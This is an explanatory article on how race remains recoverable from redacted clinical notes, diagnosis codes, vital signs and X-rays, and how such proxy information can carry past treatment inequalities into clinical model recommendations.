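# Proxy features for race in clinical models, and how to separate clinical from social signal

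## How can a medical record reveal race without naming it?

In clinical machine learning, a proxy feature for race is an input that correlates with a patient's race without naming it. The postcode is the textbook example, because people of different races tend to live in different parts of a segregated city. Medical records contain many such inputs, and a large share are ordinary words, such as a diagnosis, a mention of a relative or a remark about the patient's behaviour. Researchers train models on these records to predict which patients will die, return to hospital or need a treatment. The models can therefore use information about race that nobody meant to give them. Whether this causes harm depends on what the words record and how the models use them.

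Most of the words come from clinical notes, the free text that nurses and doctors write about a patient's condition and care. Much of the research uses MIMIC-III, a public database of de-identified records of critical care patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston between 2001 and 2012. *Gender and ethnicity bias in medicine* analysed about 1.85 million of its notes, averaging 271 words each. *Predicting Clinical Events Based on Raw Text* describes discharge summaries, which sum up a hospital stay, as full of typos, abbreviations and numbers, with many ways of saying the same thing. For example, high blood pressure may appear as "hypertension" or "htn".

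Race here means self-reported race, the category a patient gives or a hospital records for them. *Tracing the Latent Threads* (Hu, Li and Gao, 2026) used a set of 17,281 sentences from MIMIC-III in which annotators had separated direct mentions of race, such as "Pt is 42 yo AA female", from indirect ones, such as "Pt required a Spanish interpreter". Software can redact, or delete, the direct mentions before a model processes the note. The indirect ones are harder to list, and they only hint at race, since a patient who recently arrived from France may be of any race. Notes also contain many more words that no reader would take for a hint, and *Write It Like You See It* (Adam, Yang and colleagues, 2022) found that models could still distinguish Black from White patients in redacted nursing notes.

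Some of these models use only how often each word occurs and ignore word order, a representation called a bag of words (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026, *Speech and Language Processing*). For such a model, "difficult" is the same input whether the nurse meant a difficult patient or a "difficult stick", a patient whose veins are hard to get a needle into. Language models process the text as a sequence, so they can distinguish the two. They can pick up clinical meaning that word counts miss, as well as tone.

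### One word, two kinds of signal

A word's clinical signal is the information it carries about the patient's health that bears on the decision at hand. Its social signal is the information that reflects how people perceived the patient, treated them, wrote about them or placed them in society. One word often carries both. For example, "difficult stick" means the patient's veins are hard to access, which is useful to the next nurse, but "very difficult" may describe the patient's confusion or pain, or the nurse's impatience, and we can't tell which from the word alone.

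How much of a word's signal is clinical and how much is social also depends on the decision the model supports. The word "husband" has some clinical signal for a model that predicts readmission, because it bears on who will look after the patient at home, but almost none for a model that recommends a painkiller dose. The word usually appears in the notes only if the husband visited or phoned and a nurse thought it worth recording, so its presence depends on the ward as well as on whether the patient is married.

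Diagnoses carry social as well as clinical signal, because a diagnosis enters the record only after a patient has reached a doctor and the doctor has looked for the disease. "Asthma" in a note is therefore evidence of access to care as well as of asthma. Even where a disease really is more common among Black patients, the difference need not be biological, because housing, air pollution, income and earlier medical care all affect who becomes ill. The National Academies' *Rethinking Race and Ethnicity in Biomedical Research* (2025) cites the US government's standard for race data, under which the categories are a "social–political construct" and should not be interpreted as primarily biological or genetic. The National Academies conclude that race is not a suitable proxy for biological mechanisms, but report that scientists still disagree about whether it should play any part in medical decisions.

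Sickle cell disease is inherited, but the gene follows descent from regions with a history of malaria, which include parts of India and the Mediterranean as well as much of Africa. The American category "Black" only partly overlaps with that ancestry. A difference in health can be a real clinical signal, and can matter for treatment, whether or not its cause is biological.

### How weak cues add up

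Few words in a medical record reveal race on their own, but many together can. *Classification*, a chapter of the fairness textbook by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, gives a similar example from web browsing. A visit to pinterest.com was very weak evidence that an American user was a woman, but combining the many such hints in a browsing history allows a fairly accurate guess of the user's gender.

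Take an invented hospital where 10% of patients are Black and, to keep the sums short, all the others are White. Suppose that ten words are each 1.3 times as common in Black patients' notes as in White patients' notes. Suppose also that the words are independent, so that within either group a note with one of them is no more likely to have another. Before anyone opens the note, the odds that the patient is Black are 1 to 9. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on evidence, multiplies those odds by 1.3 for each of the ten words that turns up. If all ten do:

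odds = (1/9) × 1.3¹⁰ ≈ 0.111 × 13.8 ≈ 1.53

probability = 1.53 / (1 + 1.53) ≈ 0.60

One word lifts the probability from 10% to about 13%. Five lift it to 29%, and ten to about 60%.

Suppose that 10,000 of 100,000 patients are Black and the rest are White, and that each of ten words appears independently in the notes of 65% of Black patients and 50% of White patients. About 135 Black patients and 88 White patients will have all ten words in their notes, so 60% of the 223 patients with such notes are Black. Only about one patient in 450 has such a note, and guessing that the patient is Black would still be wrong 40% of the time. Most notes contain only some of the words, and each missing word is evidence that the patient is White. But a model can draw on far more than ten words. The vocabulary in one of Adam and colleagues' experiments had 54,432.

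Real words often occur together, so each adds less than this arithmetic suggests. If the ten words came in five pairs that always appeared together, the second word of each pair would add nothing and the probability would reach only 29%. If all ten always appeared together, it would reach only 13%. Clinical words partly overlap, because diabetes, obesity and high blood pressure tend to occur in the same people, and "htn" is an abbreviation of "hypertension". A naive Bayes classifier ignores this overlap and multiplies the ratios as above. According to course slides from UMass (2017), the resulting error, called double counting, can hurt both accuracy and calibration (the match between stated probabilities and actual frequencies).

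### Coefficients and AUC

Logistic regression, one of the most common methods in this research, largely avoids double counting because it learns all its weights jointly, as O'Connor explains in *Logistic Regression Classifiers* (2020). It assigns every word a number, the word's coefficient. To score a note, the model multiplies each word's count by its coefficient, adds up the products and adds a constant:

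log(p / (1 − p)) = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here p is the probability that the patient is Black, each x is a word count, each w is that word's coefficient, and b is the constant. The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds, so adding to the right-hand side multiplies the odds. The sign of a coefficient gives the direction of the evidence and its size gives the importance, as Jurafsky and Martin put it. A positive coefficient pushes the estimate towards "Black", and a negative one pushes it towards "White". If the model uses raw counts, a coefficient of 0.26 multiplies the odds by about 1.3 for each extra occurrence. A rare word as strong as the one in the invented hospital would have roughly this coefficient.

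Adam and colleagues published coefficients for notes from Columbia University Medical Center in New York. "Hypertension" had a coefficient of 0.23 and "htn" one of 0.16, both pointing towards Black patients. Because the two terms mean the same thing, their association with race is split between two coefficients. Deleting one term would probably increase the other's coefficient. A word with a small coefficient may therefore still be related to race. Even a large coefficient doesn't explain why a word is related to race.

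For a whole model, researchers mostly report the AUC ("area under the curve"). This is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen Black patient a higher score than a randomly chosen White patient, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. An AUC of 0.83 does not mean that the model is right about 83% of patients. In the invented hospital, a model with that AUC might flag three-quarters of the Black patients and a quarter of the White patients as Black. Among 1,000 patients, it would flag 75 who are Black and 225 who are White, so three in four flags would be wrong.

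### Decodable, used, harmful

Discussions of race in medical data often conflate three claims. The first is that race is decodable, meaning that someone could train a model to recover it from the data. The second is that a particular clinical model uses that information, so its output would change without it. The third is that this use harms patients. Evidence for the first claim is plentiful and easy to produce, which is probably why it is so often treated as evidence for the other two.

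In *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, Tschantz (2022) makes similar distinctions. "Capacity" is how accurately a feature can recreate the protected attribute. "Proxy use" means the feature helps cause the model's output. "Bottom line impact" is an association between the resulting decisions and the attribute. Tschantz points out that a model can use a proxy and produce unequal decisions without the proxy causing the inequality, which may come from another part of the model.

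*AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) showed that models could recover race from X-rays and other scans, and many readers inferred that diagnostic models must be relying on it. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this inference in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*. They trained a simple classifier to recover race from the internal numbers that existing models use to represent an X-ray. It distinguished Black from White patients with an average AUC of 0.83 across six models. They then subtracted from those numbers whatever a linear formula could attribute to race and retrained the classifiers that detect ten findings such as pneumonia. AUC fell by 0.0015. Heart failure was harder to decode, with an AUC of 0.774, but removing it lowered the AUC for detecting findings by 0.018, twelve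 times as much.

So the data clearly contained information about race, but the classifiers hardly used it. The AUC gap between the best and worst served of four racial categories still averaged 0.069 across nine models, and subtracting race barely changed it. Kim and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to differences between the groups in how often the findings occur and how they look, and to noise from the smaller groups.

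However, the subtraction removes only what a linear formula can find. A more flexible network could still recover race afterwards, with an AUC of 0.91, and a more flexible disease classifier might have used what was left. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* takes the opposite view, that encoding demographic attributes leads to fairness gaps. Kim and colleagues' result cannot rule that out for every model, but it does show that a high AUC for race is not enough to conclude that a model depends on race.

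Using a proxy for race can help patients or harm them. The word "sickle" is far more common in Black patients' notes, and a model that warns of a sickle cell crisis should use it because those patients benefit. A model that learns from past painkiller prescriptions can do harm. Adam and colleagues cite research in which emergency doctors were about 30% less likely to prescribe pain relief for acute pain to Black patients than to White patients. Using such prescriptions as the training target introduces label bias, because they record unequal past decisions instead of medical need. The model then scores best by copying the inequality, using whatever words reveal race. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024) makes the general point that when the target itself correlates with a protected characteristic, any sufficiently accurate model will reproduce the correlation.

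### Is every correlated word a problem?

There is a decent case for suspecting every word that correlates with race, because even weak cues add up. *Fairness-Aware Machine Learning* observes that no one can list the dangerous combinations beforehand. If a developer deletes the race field, the learning algorithm can find what *Classification* calls a redundant encoding of race in the remaining features, and the new model may behave just like the old one.

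Removing every feature that correlates with race would remove nearly the whole medical record, including diabetes, asthma and high blood pressure, which a doctor would want included in any model. Tschantz notes that there are so many ways to measure association that an auditor could go "proxy fishing" and flag almost any feature as a proxy. Some correlations also depend more on the place than on the patients. For example, "kosher" and "Hebrew" predict White race in the Columbia notes, which reflects New York's population. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* found that models predicting race from heart ultrasound relied on known confounders (other characteristics that differ between the groups) and generalized poorly from one institution to another.

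*Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) starts from a strict definition, in which a proxy must perfectly predict the protected attribute and have a causal effect on the output. The causal condition is sensible, but requiring perfect prediction would rule out every word in a clinical note, even ten words that together reveal race. Tschantz's alternative fits text better because it treats being a proxy as a matter of degree. Under it, auditors should begin with the features that have the most capacity to act as proxies, or that show other signs of proxy discrimination, such as a real influence on the output. For medical models, it makes sense to also consider whether the training target is itself a record of unequal care. By these criteria, "sickle" is a low priority in a model for sickle cell crisis, despite its strong correlation with race. If a model learned from past decisions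 about pain relief, "difficult" should be among the first words checked, even though it correlates only weakly with race.

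## How much racial information survives when race terms are deleted?

Adam and colleagues ran the founding study of how much racial information survives redaction, using nurses' notes from Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston (the MIMIC-III database) and from Columbia in New York. The Boston data contained 668,768 notes on 28,032 patients, 10% of them Black, and the New York data contained about 3.55 million notes on 29,807 patients, 20% of them Black. The sample included only the first intensive care stay of each patient, adult or newborn, whose recorded race was Black or White.

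To find the terms to delete, the researchers trained a logistic regression to predict race from the original notes and reviewed its most predictive words by hand. They chose six: "African-American", "African", "Black" and "Creole" for Black patients, and "Caucasian" and "White" for White patients. The software ignored case when deleting them, so it presumably also removed "white" from "white count" and "black" from "black stool". In the Columbia notes, which still contained identifying details, the researchers also deleted area codes, parts of hospital names and places such as Harlem and Brooklyn. They did not delete "Russian", which was one of the strongest predictors of a White patient at both hospitals, so some of the racial information survived only because the list was short.

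They then trained four models on the redacted notes. Logistic regression, XGBoost (which adds up many small decision trees), and an ensemble of the two used word counts from all of a patient's notes joined together. The fourth model was SciBERT, a language model pretrained on scientific abstracts, which can process only 512 tokens (words or parts of words) at a time. It therefore classified each note separately, and the researchers counted a patient as predicted Black if any one of the patient's notes was classified that way. This rule is crude because MIMIC patients had about 24 notes each, so a model that wrongly flagged a random 5% of White patients' notes would label about 70% of White patients as Black.

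The ensemble did best, with an AUC of 0.83 at Beth Israel and 0.78 at Columbia on redacted notes from patients held out of training. At Beth Israel, logistic regression alone reached 0.78 and XGBoost 0.81, and adding two-word phrases to the single words did not improve the ensemble. Adam and colleagues published no AUC for the unredacted notes, so we can't tell what share of the racial information the redaction removed.

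Adam and colleagues checked whether the models were detecting differences in illness or ward between Black and White patients by testing them within subgroups, one characteristic at a time. The AUC was 0.80 in Boston and 0.76 in New York among patients with diabetes, 0.82 and 0.80 among those with high blood pressure, and 0.81 and 0.71 in the newborn units. No subgroup fell below 0.7. Diabetes alone does not explain the overall result, because the diagnosis can do little to separate patients by race when all of them have it. But the patients within each subgroup could still differ in age, marital status and every other illness.

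### Deleting more words

When Adam and colleagues next deleted common skin-related words, which the models relied on, the ensemble's AUC on MIMIC fell from 0.83 to 0.76. Without the 25 most predictive words for each race (50 in total), the AUC was 0.73, so the ensemble kept about 70% of its advantage over chance.

They conclude that the signals of race are "deeply rooted in the text". This seems right, given how many weak and overlapping cues the notes contain. But they deleted only fifty words from a vocabulary of tens of thousands, so it's unclear how many would have to be deleted to remove the signal, or how much clinical information would be lost by then.

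*On the Difficulty of Disentangling Race in Representations of Clinical Notes* describes attempts, also on MIMIC-III, to remove race from a language model's numerical representations of notes rather than from the notes themselves. One technique searched for a part of the network that captured clinical content without predicting race, but found none. Two others made race somewhat harder to predict, but also made the models much worse at recognising eight medical conditions. When a clinical concept correlates with race, a model cannot represent the concept without also representing some information about race.

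### Can doctors tell?

Adam and colleagues also asked 42 physicians to guess patients' race from redacted MIMIC notes. Each physician saw ten notes, five about Black patients and five about White patients. They were right 54% of the time. Physicians described about three-quarters of their 420 answers as complete guesses. When they said they had "some idea" of the patient's race, which happened for 43 answers, they were right only 40% of the time. Physicians mostly defaulted to White, so they correctly identified 70% of the White patients and 37% of the Black patients.

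This 54% is not comparable to the model's AUC of 0.83. The researchers chose ten notes so that the model was right about four, wrong about four and unsure about two, so it would also have scored about 50% on them. The physicians saw only one note per patient, while the ensemble had the notes from the whole stay, and unlike the model, they had not first learned from thousands of labeled examples. With only ten patients, a different selection could easily have given a different figure.

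The test does support the narrower claim that a doctor who reads a redacted note will probably not notice any clue to the patient's race. This matters because a hospital might ask doctors to check whether a model is using suspicious words. Prosecutors face a similar problem in California, where the law requires them to make race-blind charging decisions based on redacted police reports. *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (2026) considers using language models to test whether such reports still reveal race. The models may lack a senior prosecutor's knowledge of the county, but they may be better than any human at inferring race from text. An auditor who relies only on human readers could therefore approve a text from which a model can still infer race.

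### Why an earlier study found so little

Four years before Adam and colleagues, Boag, Doss and colleagues (2018) predicted race much less accurately from the same database in *What's in a Note?*. Their best model distinguished White from non-White patients with an AUC of only 0.62, compared with 0.91 for men and women, even though they had not deleted the race terms. They concluded that ethnicity is inherently difficult to predict from notes, largely because notes seldom state it.

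Adam and colleagues blame the pooling of all non-White patients into one group. Suppose that a word appears in the notes of 10% of White patients, 13% of Black patients and 7% of Asian patients. The word helps a little to tell any two of these groups apart. But if equal numbers of Black and Asian patients are pooled as "non-White", the word appears in 10% of that group's notes too, so it no longer helps to tell them from White patients. The real non-White group was probably also heavily mixed. About 8,700 of Boag and colleagues' 29,979 patients were non-White, and Adam and colleagues found only 2,014 Black adults in the database, so Black patients probably made up no more than about a quarter of the pooled group.

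Boag and colleagues also discarded most of the text, keeping only the 20 words with the highest tf-idf from each of the first 24 notes of a stay. Tf-idf is high for words that are frequent in a note but rare among other patients. Filtering this way tends to remove ordinary words that are each only slightly more common in one group's notes but that together can help predict race. Neither team tested the two explanations separately, so we can't say how much each contributed. A low AUC for race doesn't show that a record is free of racial information, because the auditor may have used the wrong groups or a poor model.

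### Diagnosis codes, keywords, vital signs and X-rays

Deleting the notes altogether would still leave racial information in the record. To fill in race where research databases lack it, Kim, Gao and Rzhetsky (2018), in *RIDDLE*, predicted it from age, gender and standard codes for diagnoses, procedures and visits. They trained a neural network on about 15,000 of these features for more than 1.5 million patients in Chicago and New York. It classified patients as White, Black, Hispanic or Other with 66.8% accuracy, compared with 53% for always answering "Other". The average AUC across the four categories was 0.83, and it fell only to 0.80 when a random 30% of the entries were hidden.

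The ten most predictive codes included high blood pressure, back pain, mammograms, routine examinations and HIV counselling, so the network was using the care that people sought and received as well as their diseases. Kim, Gao and Rzhetsky suggest that differences in occupation, access to preventive care, lifestyle and genetic variation could all contribute, but the codes alone can't separate these explanations. The data also mix two cities, so if hospitals in one city recorded "Other" more often, a network could gain accuracy by learning local coding habits.

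Another option is to keep only words with an obvious clinical purpose, rather than delete suspicious words from the full text. Davenport, Sirrianni and Chisolm (2024) in effect tested this in *Machine learning data sources in pediatric sleep research*. They recorded only whether each of 178 words and phrases about sleep appeared in 111,078 notes on 44,244 children from one primary care network in Ohio. A regression using only this information predicted which of six racial and ethnic categories a child belonged to, with an average AUC of 0.72. Notes on White children tended to contain specific sleep problems, while notes on other children more often contained broad descriptions or daytime effects, such as napping and irritability.

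Davenport and colleagues write that the keywords would ideally have no power to predict race. That would be right if children in every group had the same sleep problems and their parents mentioned them equally often. Otherwise, even impartial doctors would write notes that differ by race. The study had no independent measure of the children's sleep, so it can't show how much of the difference came from the doctors.

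Even four vital signs contain some information about race. In *Bias in vital signs?*, Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025) matched 844 Black patients with 844 White patients on age, gender, diagnosis and severity of illness. Their best model distinguished the two groups with an AUC of 0.74, using heart rate, breathing rate, blood pressure and oxygen saturation from the first day of intensive care. Matching on exact age, instead of within five years, gave an AUC of 0.78, so small age differences don't explain the result.

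Much of the signal came from the pulse oximeter, which estimates blood oxygen by shining light through the skin and gives readings that are affected by skin colour. Models that used these readings, together with heart and breathing rates, reached an AUC of 0.72. When Velichkovska and colleagues replaced the oximeter readings with oxygen measurements taken through a line in an artery, the AUC fell to 0.60. Most of the racial information in the oximeter readings therefore seems to come from how the device measures oxygen, not from patients' oxygen levels. How often staff took measurements revealed very little about race, with an AUC of 0.57. Among patients with heart failure, the model using all four vital signs did no better than chance, though the matched sample was too small to support firm conclusions about one subgroup.

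Chest X-rays contain much more racial information. Gichoya and colleagues reported AUCs of 0.91 to 0.99 for predicting race from them, including on images from hospitals that had supplied no training data. In two of their datasets, a model given only the diagnostic labels reached no more than 0.61, so the diseases in the labels explain little of the result. RIDDLE probably scored higher than this labels-only model, at 0.83, partly because it had thousands of codes, while a chest X-ray dataset has a short list of labels.

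### What later work adds, and how far the results generalise

*Vectors Are Not Neutral* (Liu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested a more recent language model, Llama-3.1-8B, on summarizing hospital stays from discharge notes in MIMIC-IV, the successor to MIMIC-III. The researchers then used a simple classifier to try to recover the patient's recorded race from the model's internal numbers. With five equally sized categories, guessing would be right 20% of the time. The classifier was right about 32% of the time when it used the numbers averaged over the whole input, and about 23% of the time when it used only those for the last token. An auditor who looked only at the last token would have concluded that little information about race remained.

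Telling the model to stay neutral about demographics hardly changed this, but 46% of the summaries now contained words such as "race" or "racial identity", apparently because the instruction had mentioned them. Liu and colleagues trained another classifier on summaries written by the hospital's staff. It reached an average AUC of 0.62, so the model did not create the association.

These figures are well below 0.83, but the task was harder because it involved five groups instead of two, and the input was part of one discharge note instead of every nursing note from a stay. Liu and colleagues point out that the race field in hospital databases can be incomplete and that its meaning varies between institutions, so some of the classifier's apparent errors may be errors in the record.

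Liu and colleagues treat recoverable race as a privacy risk. This risk differs from that of revealing whose records a model was trained on. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (Askari and Golnari, 2026) measured both in chest X-ray models and found almost no relation between how clearly a patient's demographics could be recovered and how easily an attacker could tell that the patient was in the training data.

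The evidence on clinical text comes from very few hospitals. Boag and colleagues and Liu and colleagues used notes from Beth Israel Deaconess, as did half of Adam and colleagues' study, so the three studies are not independent confirmations. Adam and colleagues trained and tested separate models at their Boston and New York hospitals. Race was recoverable at both, but the study doesn't show that a model trained in Boston would work in New York, and the most predictive words differed between the two. The vital-signs database covers 208 hospitals, but it had only 177 usable Asian American and 84 Native American patients, and the researchers excluded both groups. Hu and colleagues could find only one clinical dataset suitable for their work on racial cues in text, and it had enough data for three racial groups.

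Quite different kinds of record give similar results, and so do texts outside medicine. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) reports that race was still quite predictable from job applications after names, pronouns and other obvious indicators were removed. Models could therefore probably recover race from redacted notes at most American hospitals, though the AUC and the words that predict race will probably vary a lot from hospital to hospital.

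### How the information reaches a recommendation

These findings don't mean that a model will treat patients unequally, but Adam and colleagues ran a simulation with real notes and an invented treatment to show how one could. They used all 2,014 Black adults in their MIMIC sample and 2,014 randomly chosen White adults. They randomly assigned an imaginary condition, such as acute pain, to half of the patients in each group. Patients with the condition were eligible for treatment, but the simulated doctors treated White patients more often. With a 10-point gap, for example, 80% of eligible White patients and 70% of eligible Black patients were treated.

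The researchers trained a logistic regression to predict the treatment from the redacted notes and the presence of the condition. The model had no direct information about race. Over 100 runs, a 10-point gap in the training data led to a gap of about 3 points in the model's recommendations, and a 30-point gap led to a gap of nearly 10 points.

A short derivation shows why roughly a third of the gap came through. It is an illustration that assumes an ideal model, and Adam and colleagues do not give it. Let *a* be the treatment rate for eligible White patients and *g* the training gap, so that the rate for eligible Black patients is *a* − *g*. Let *q* be the probability, given the note, that the patient is Black. Suppose that treatment depends on race but not otherwise on the note. The ideal model's score, meaning its predicted probability of treatment, is then a weighted average of the two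 rates:

score = (1 − q) × a + q × (a − g) = a − g × q

Averaging this within each group and subtracting gives:

gap in mean scores = g × (mean q for Black patients − mean q for White patients)

The part in brackets is the share of the training gap that passes into the scores. It is 0 if the notes contain no information about race and 1 if one can identify race perfectly from them. If the mean of *q* were 0.65 for Black patients and 0.35 for White patients, the share would be 0.30. A 10-point training gap would then become a 3-point gap in the scores, and a 30-point gap would become 9 points, close to the simulation results.

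The share depends on how well the notes reveal race and on the mix of patients. The table below gives rough values, assuming that the model's probabilities are accurate and that its evidence, measured in log-odds, is normally distributed with the same variance in each group.

| AUC for race | Share passed on, equal numbers of Black and White patients | Share passed on, 10% Black patients |
|---|---|---|
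| 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| 0.78 | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| 0.73 | 0.16 | 0.08 |

Under these assumptions, deleting fifty words, which lowered the AUC from 0.83 to 0.73, would halve the share passed on, even though the ensemble kept most of its advantage over guessing. Deleting words might therefore help more than one would expect from the AUC. The share is also smaller when few patients are Black, because the model is then rarely confident that any particular patient is Black. The simulation used groups of equal size, so it probably overstates how much bias would pass through this route at Beth Israel, where 10% of the patients were Black.

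However, the gap can be very different if a hospital turns the scores into yes-or-no recommendations. With the earlier treatment rates of 80% and 70%, every eligible patient's ideal score lies between 0.70 and 0.80. If the cut-off is 0.5, the model recommends treatment for all of them and the gap disappears. If the cut-off is 0.75, it recommends treatment only for patients whose notes make them more likely to be White than Black. With equal numbers of White and Black patients and an AUC of 0.83, that is about 75% of White patients and 25% of Black patients, a 50-point gap compared with 10 points in the training data.

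The simulated model was less biased than the decisions it learned from (3 points versus 10), so a hospital that followed it strictly would have narrowed the gap. But hospitals usually give a model's advice to doctors, who make the final decision, and the simulation doesn't cover what happens when a biased doctor receives biased advice.

The simulation's main limitation is that its doctors considered only the condition and the patient's race. Real doctors also respond to the severity of the illness and to much else that nurses write down, so some of the resulting gap could be medically justified. The bias could also be worse than the formula implies. Suppose that doctors give less pain relief to patients they consider difficult, and that nurses use the word "difficult" more often for Black patients. A model could then learn to recommend less pain relief whenever the word appears, which would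 reproduce the unequal treatment even if the note as a whole predicted race poorly.

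## What do comorbidity terms, family references and skin findings record?

Adam and colleagues took the 25 words that best predicted each race and sorted them into categories such as comorbidities (a patient's other illnesses), personal details and skin findings. The table regroups some of the strongest predictors by subject. A positive coefficient means the word predicts that a patient is Black.

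| Subject | Boston | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Illness | sickle 0.07, htn 0.07, asthma 0.07 | hypothyroidism −0.40, sickle 0.26, anxiety −0.18, asthma 0.16 |
| Family | members 0.15, husband −0.09 | spouse −0.19 |
| Skin | mongolian 1.00, reddened −0.44, ecchymotic −0.24, pale −0.11 | mongolian 0.21, pale −0.20, ecchymotic −0.19, reddened −0.18 |
| Religion and language | russian −0.15 | russian −0.43, baptist 0.31, kosher −0.30, hebrew −0.20 |
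| Route into hospital | osh −0.09 | er 0.18 |

The coefficients are only a rough guide to a word's importance. New York patients had about 119 notes each and Boston patients about 24, so the two hospitals' coefficients aren't directly comparable. The regression's penalty also tends to drop some overlapping words, so a related word can be missing from the list.

For an illness to appear in a note, the patient must have it, a doctor must diagnose it and somebody must write it down. Leaving aside mistaken diagnoses:

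share of patients with the word = share who have the illness × share of those with a diagnosis × share of diagnosed patients whose notes mention it

If an illness is equally common in two groups, but doctors diagnose 60% of cases in one and 40% in the other, its name will be one and a half times as common in the first group's notes. You can't tell from word counts which of the three factors differs. For that, you need a measure of the illness that doesn't depend on the patient's own doctor, such as a survey that tests a random sample of people.

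### Illnesses

Sickle cell disease itself explains nearly all of the association between the term "sickle" and race. The disease is far more common among Black Americans, and its attacks of severe pain make it hard to miss.

Hypertension also seems to reflect a real difference in prevalence. In a national health survey conducted between 2021 and 2023, 58.0% of Black adults had hypertension after adjustment for age, compared with 44.5% of all adults (Fryar and Kit, *QuickStats*, 2024). Black patients don't seem to go undiagnosed more often. Among adults with uncontrolled hypertension, 47.4% of Black adults were unaware of it, compared with 57.8% of White adults (Patient Care Online, 2024).

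In *Risk factors of undiagnosed and uncontrolled hypertension in primary care patients*, Adediran, Owens and colleagues (2024) studied 24,915 patients in Utah whose readings or prescriptions indicated hypertension. The diagnosis was missing from the records of 27.8% of the Black patients and 28.2% of the White patients, but after adjustment for age, insurance and other illnesses, Black patients' odds of being undiagnosed were 39% lower than White patients'. The unadjusted rates were similar because the Black patients were younger, and doctors miss hypertension more often in younger people. Within each age band, a smaller share of Black patients lacked a diagnosis.

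A model that counts words makes no such adjustment. In clinics like these, most of the racial gap in how often "hypertension" appears would come from the illness itself, and diagnosis would hardly change it. But the study had only 668 Black patients and could include only people with a blood pressure reading on file.

The word "asthma" is harder to interpret. Adam and colleagues cite research showing that asthma is more common among Black patients. But intensive care notes describe people who became severely ill, so the word may also record poor treatment of the disease before admission. Earlier prescriptions and breathing tests would help to separate higher prevalence from poor treatment.

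"Hypothyroidism", an underactive thyroid gland, was the second-strongest predictor of White race in New York. *Overall, sex-and race/ethnicity-specific prevalence of thyroid dysfunction in US adolescents* offers some evidence of a real racial difference. Among 2,182 adolescents, those with hypothyroidism were more often White and more often had antibodies against the thyroid. However, only about 1.4% had the condition, and results from teenagers are weak evidence about intensive care patients. *Update on the Risk Factors for Thyroid Dysfunction in Pregnancy* cites a study in which African American women had lower levels of TSH, a hormone that usually rises when the thyroid is underactive. The researchers attributed this mainly to a pregnancy hormone, so the finding has little bearing on other patients.

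Testing and treatment also appear to be unequal. *Evaluating health outcomes in the treatment of hypothyroidism* describes American research on people over 65 in which White women were the most likely to start thyroid hormone, and Canadian research in which non-White people were less likely to receive a thyroid test. Age probably contributes too, because hypothyroidism becomes more common with age. The word "hearing", presumably often from "hard of hearing", also predicted White race in New York, which suggests that the White patients there were older. The difference in hypothyroidism is probably real, but I expect it to look larger in the notes than it is in the population.

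Unlike hypertension, anxiety has no reading or blood test that can confirm it. The word "anxiety" predicted White race in New York. In Boston, a topic model, which groups words that tend to occur together, showed that discussion of anxiety was more common in White patients' notes.

The best evidence of underdiagnosis in Black patients comes from new mothers. Hall, Montoya and colleagues (2026), in *Racial differences in diagnosis of perinatal mood and anxiety disorders*, linked a survey of mothers in Michigan to claims from Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes. All 1,216 mothers in the analysis had reported symptoms. In the year before or after the birth, 44.5% of the White mothers had a diagnosis of a mood or anxiety disorder, compared with 27.2% of the Black mothers. Adjusting for age, other illnesses and stressful events did not narrow the gap.

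All the mothers had the same type of insurance, so insurance type can't explain the difference. But the survey covered depression, while the diagnoses included anxiety, so the study doesn't isolate anxiety. A diagnosis counted only if it appeared in one hospital claim or two outpatient claims, so mothers with fewer appointments had less chance of qualifying. Hall and colleagues also cite a study in seven parts of the country that found no racial difference in diagnoses that mothers reported themselves.

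Diagnoses do not match reported symptoms in other groups either. In *Mental health outcomes among United States remote-eligible working adults post COVID-19*, White adults had lower odds of reporting frequent anxiety but higher odds of an anxiety diagnosis. *Prevalence and demographic variation of cardiovascular, renal, metabolic, and mental health conditions* describes a similar mismatch in England. Primary care records there showed depression and anxiety three times as often in White patients as in Black or Asian patients, although a survey had found more symptoms among Black and Asian people.

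The gap in the notes may also reflect a real difference in illness. *The illusion of inclusion* reports that in published studies, Black Americans have had rates of common mental disorders similar to or lower than those of White Americans, although their illnesses last longer and they receive less competent care. But a lower rate of illness can't explain why diagnoses differ among people who all report symptoms. Underdiagnosis therefore probably accounts for part of the gap, though these studies don't show how much.

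In intensive care, "anxiety" is often a nurse's description of how a patient seems, not a diagnosis. *Gender and ethnicity bias in medicine* compared how staff in Boston wrote about emotion in Black and White patients' notes, adjusting for the diagnosis and the writer. Negative emotion words, a category that includes "anxious" and "pain", made up 1.39% of the words for Black patients and 1.42% for White patients, a difference of one word in every twelve notes of average length.

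### Family

In Boston, "members", mostly from the phrase "family members", was associated with Black patients and "husband" with White patients, partly because more of the White women were married. Adam and colleagues therefore counted how many married women had each term in their notes at least once.

| Term | Black married women | White married women |
|---|---|---|
| husband | 50% | 64% |
| family members | 22% | 14% |
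| father | 2% | 5% |

Marriage can't explain these gaps, but the amount of text might explain some of them. Suppose that every note on a married woman has a 4% chance of mentioning her husband, whatever her race, and that the notes are independent. The chance of at least one mention in *n* notes is then:

1 − 0.96ⁿ

The chance that at least one note mentions a husband is 50% for 17 notes and 64% for 25. If Black women had 17 notes each and White women had 25, perhaps because of longer stays, that difference would produce the whole "husband" gap even if nurses mentioned husbands at the same rate per note.

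However, more text should also produce more mentions of "family members", and that phrase was less common for White women. With the same 17 and 25 notes, the phrase would have to appear in about 1.5% of notes on Black women and 0.6% of notes on White women to give the percentages in the table. So the amount of text can't explain both gaps. Adam and colleagues don't give the number of notes by race, so we don't know how much the amount of text contributes to the "husband" gap.

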